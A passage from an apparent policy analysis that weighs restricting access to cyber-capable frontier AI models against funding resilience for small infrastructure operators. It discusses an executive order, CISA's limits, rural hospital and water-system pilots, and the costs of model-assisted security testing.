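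Spare servers, networks split into separate parts and crews that can run the pumps by hand would help protect many of the systems that the Glasswing firms' repairs do not reach, and they remain useful when attackers get a better model. But resilience is slow to build. Replacing a town's pump controllers can take years, while a restriction can start on the day a developer finishes its model. The Stimson Center article concedes that temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos.

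Its claim that restriction diverts resources is less well supported. Anthropic paid for Glasswing's credits, and a company's decision to withhold a model does not reduce a water utility's budget. The alarm over Mythos may have increased the resources available to small operators, since the executive order that followed in June included a promise of assistance to them. Any diversion of attention is harder to measure, but senior officials who spend weeks arguing about one jailbreak have less time for other work.

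RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from a British defence think tank, makes the point more cautiously. It warns that concern about frontier models might crowd out basic measures such as secure logins, resistance to phishing and checks on software suppliers. But it accepts that there are reasonable arguments for giving different users different levels of access, including vetting experts and controlling where they use the model. It objects mainly to tiers without published criteria or any recourse for those left out.

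That position fits the evidence better than treating restriction and resilience as alternatives. A few months of restriction are most valuable if somebody uses them to protect organisations that would otherwise still be vulnerable when the restriction stops working. This work depends largely on money and staff, which neither Anthropic's list of partners nor a licensing law would provide.

### What the executive order offers small operators

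Section 2(c)(iii) of Executive Order 14409, as printed in the Federal Register, covers state and local authorities and infrastructure operators "such as rural hospitals, community banks, and local utilities". It required the Department of Homeland Security, acting through CISA, to issue directives and guidance within 30 days to help these organisations get cybersecurity tools and services, which could include covered frontier models "where appropriate".

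The order does not guarantee that infrastructure operators will get help. CISA's binding directives apply only to federal civilian agencies, so it can give a rural hospital guidance but cannot require anyone to help. Officials decide when a frontier model is appropriate. The order also depends on Congress providing the money, and it gives a utility no right to sue if no help arrives.

Section 2(e) concerns whether existing federal grants could support applicants developing AI tools to detect vulnerabilities. Such funding could lead to better scanners, but it would not pay for a technician to install patches or for a new controller where no patch exists.

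The practical help announced so far has mostly been conventional and small. The Office of the National Cyber Director started a pilot for water systems in Texas and, in late October, Project Lifeline 250, a six-month pilot for rural hospitals in South Carolina. Starks reports that companies including Cisco and Microsoft are providing free services that will help defend hospital networks, supply backup devices so that care can continue after an attack, and identify and replace risky old equipment. This help is close to what the resilience argument recommends.

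One of the hospitals is in the small city of Newberry, according to Greenville Business Magazine's *Newberry Hospital Chosen for Free Federal Cybersecurity Pilot Program* (2026). The White House has not announced what will happen after the six months. A hospital that loses its monitoring in the spring will keep any replacement equipment it got from the project but will have to find someone else to watch its network.

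A charity-funded project, the Water Watch Center, has reached further. Run by the National Rural Water Association and DEF CON Franklin, a group of volunteer hackers, it pays security firms to monitor and advise rural water systems. By late November it was helping utilities in 26 states. Geller (2026) reported in August, in *Civil-society initiative will pay cybersecurity vendors to protect rural water systems*, that the center's founders depend on philanthropic grants and that DEF CON Franklin's founder said the federal government would ultimately have to step in.

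### Bringing the model's work to the operator

Projects like these could also bring the benefits of restricted models to operators who should not have their own accounts. An approved security firm would get the utility's written permission and run Heron against a copy of its network, since testing live equipment might stop a pump. The firm's staff would check the results and give the technician a short list of fixes, such as three for this week. The firm would keep the full results on its own, better protected computers.

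Developers would have to explicitly permit companies with access to use a model on other organizations' networks. According to Mosk, Anthropic gave the Glasswing launch partners the model to use on their own software and on open-source software. Cisco or Microsoft would therefore seem to need wider permission to use it on a South Carolina hospital's network.

Running the model would be a small part of the cost. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on the British institute's hardest simulated network cost $168. If a run for a real utility cost the same, testing 10,000 utilities once would cost about $1.7 million. Having a specialist spend 20 hours with each utility, at $150 an hour, to check the results and help with repairs would add $30 million, or about 95 percent of the total. Real networks may cost more to test, and new equipment would cost far more than the testing or the specialists' time.

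This limits how much subsidised access can help. OpenAI's $1 billion in credits would pay for a very large number of model runs, but operators would still need people to install patches. Developers could help more by letting operators spend part of such a subsidy on staff from an approved firm.

Sharing findings is even cheaper. If a firm discovers that one model of pump controller accepts commands without a password, it can tell the manufacturer. Once there is a fix or a safe workaround, a trade association can send every affected utility one page of instructions. Nobody needs a clearance, and utilities that were never tested also benefit. The instructions should describe how to secure the controller without explaining how to exploit the flaw, because some utilities will take months to act.

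CISA would be the natural agency to coordinate this work, but the administration has proposed cutting its budget by $700 million for 2027, according to the Stimson Center. The proposed cut is about 22 times the cost of the hypothetical programme for 10,000 utilities. In September CISA was also looking for general infrastructure experts rather than advisers who specialise in one sector (Geller, 2026, *CISA looks to recruit general infrastructure security experts rather than sector-focused advisers*). Generalists are useful to a short-staffed agency because they can move to wherever the latest attack is, but a utility with an old pump controller may need someone who has experience with that equipment.
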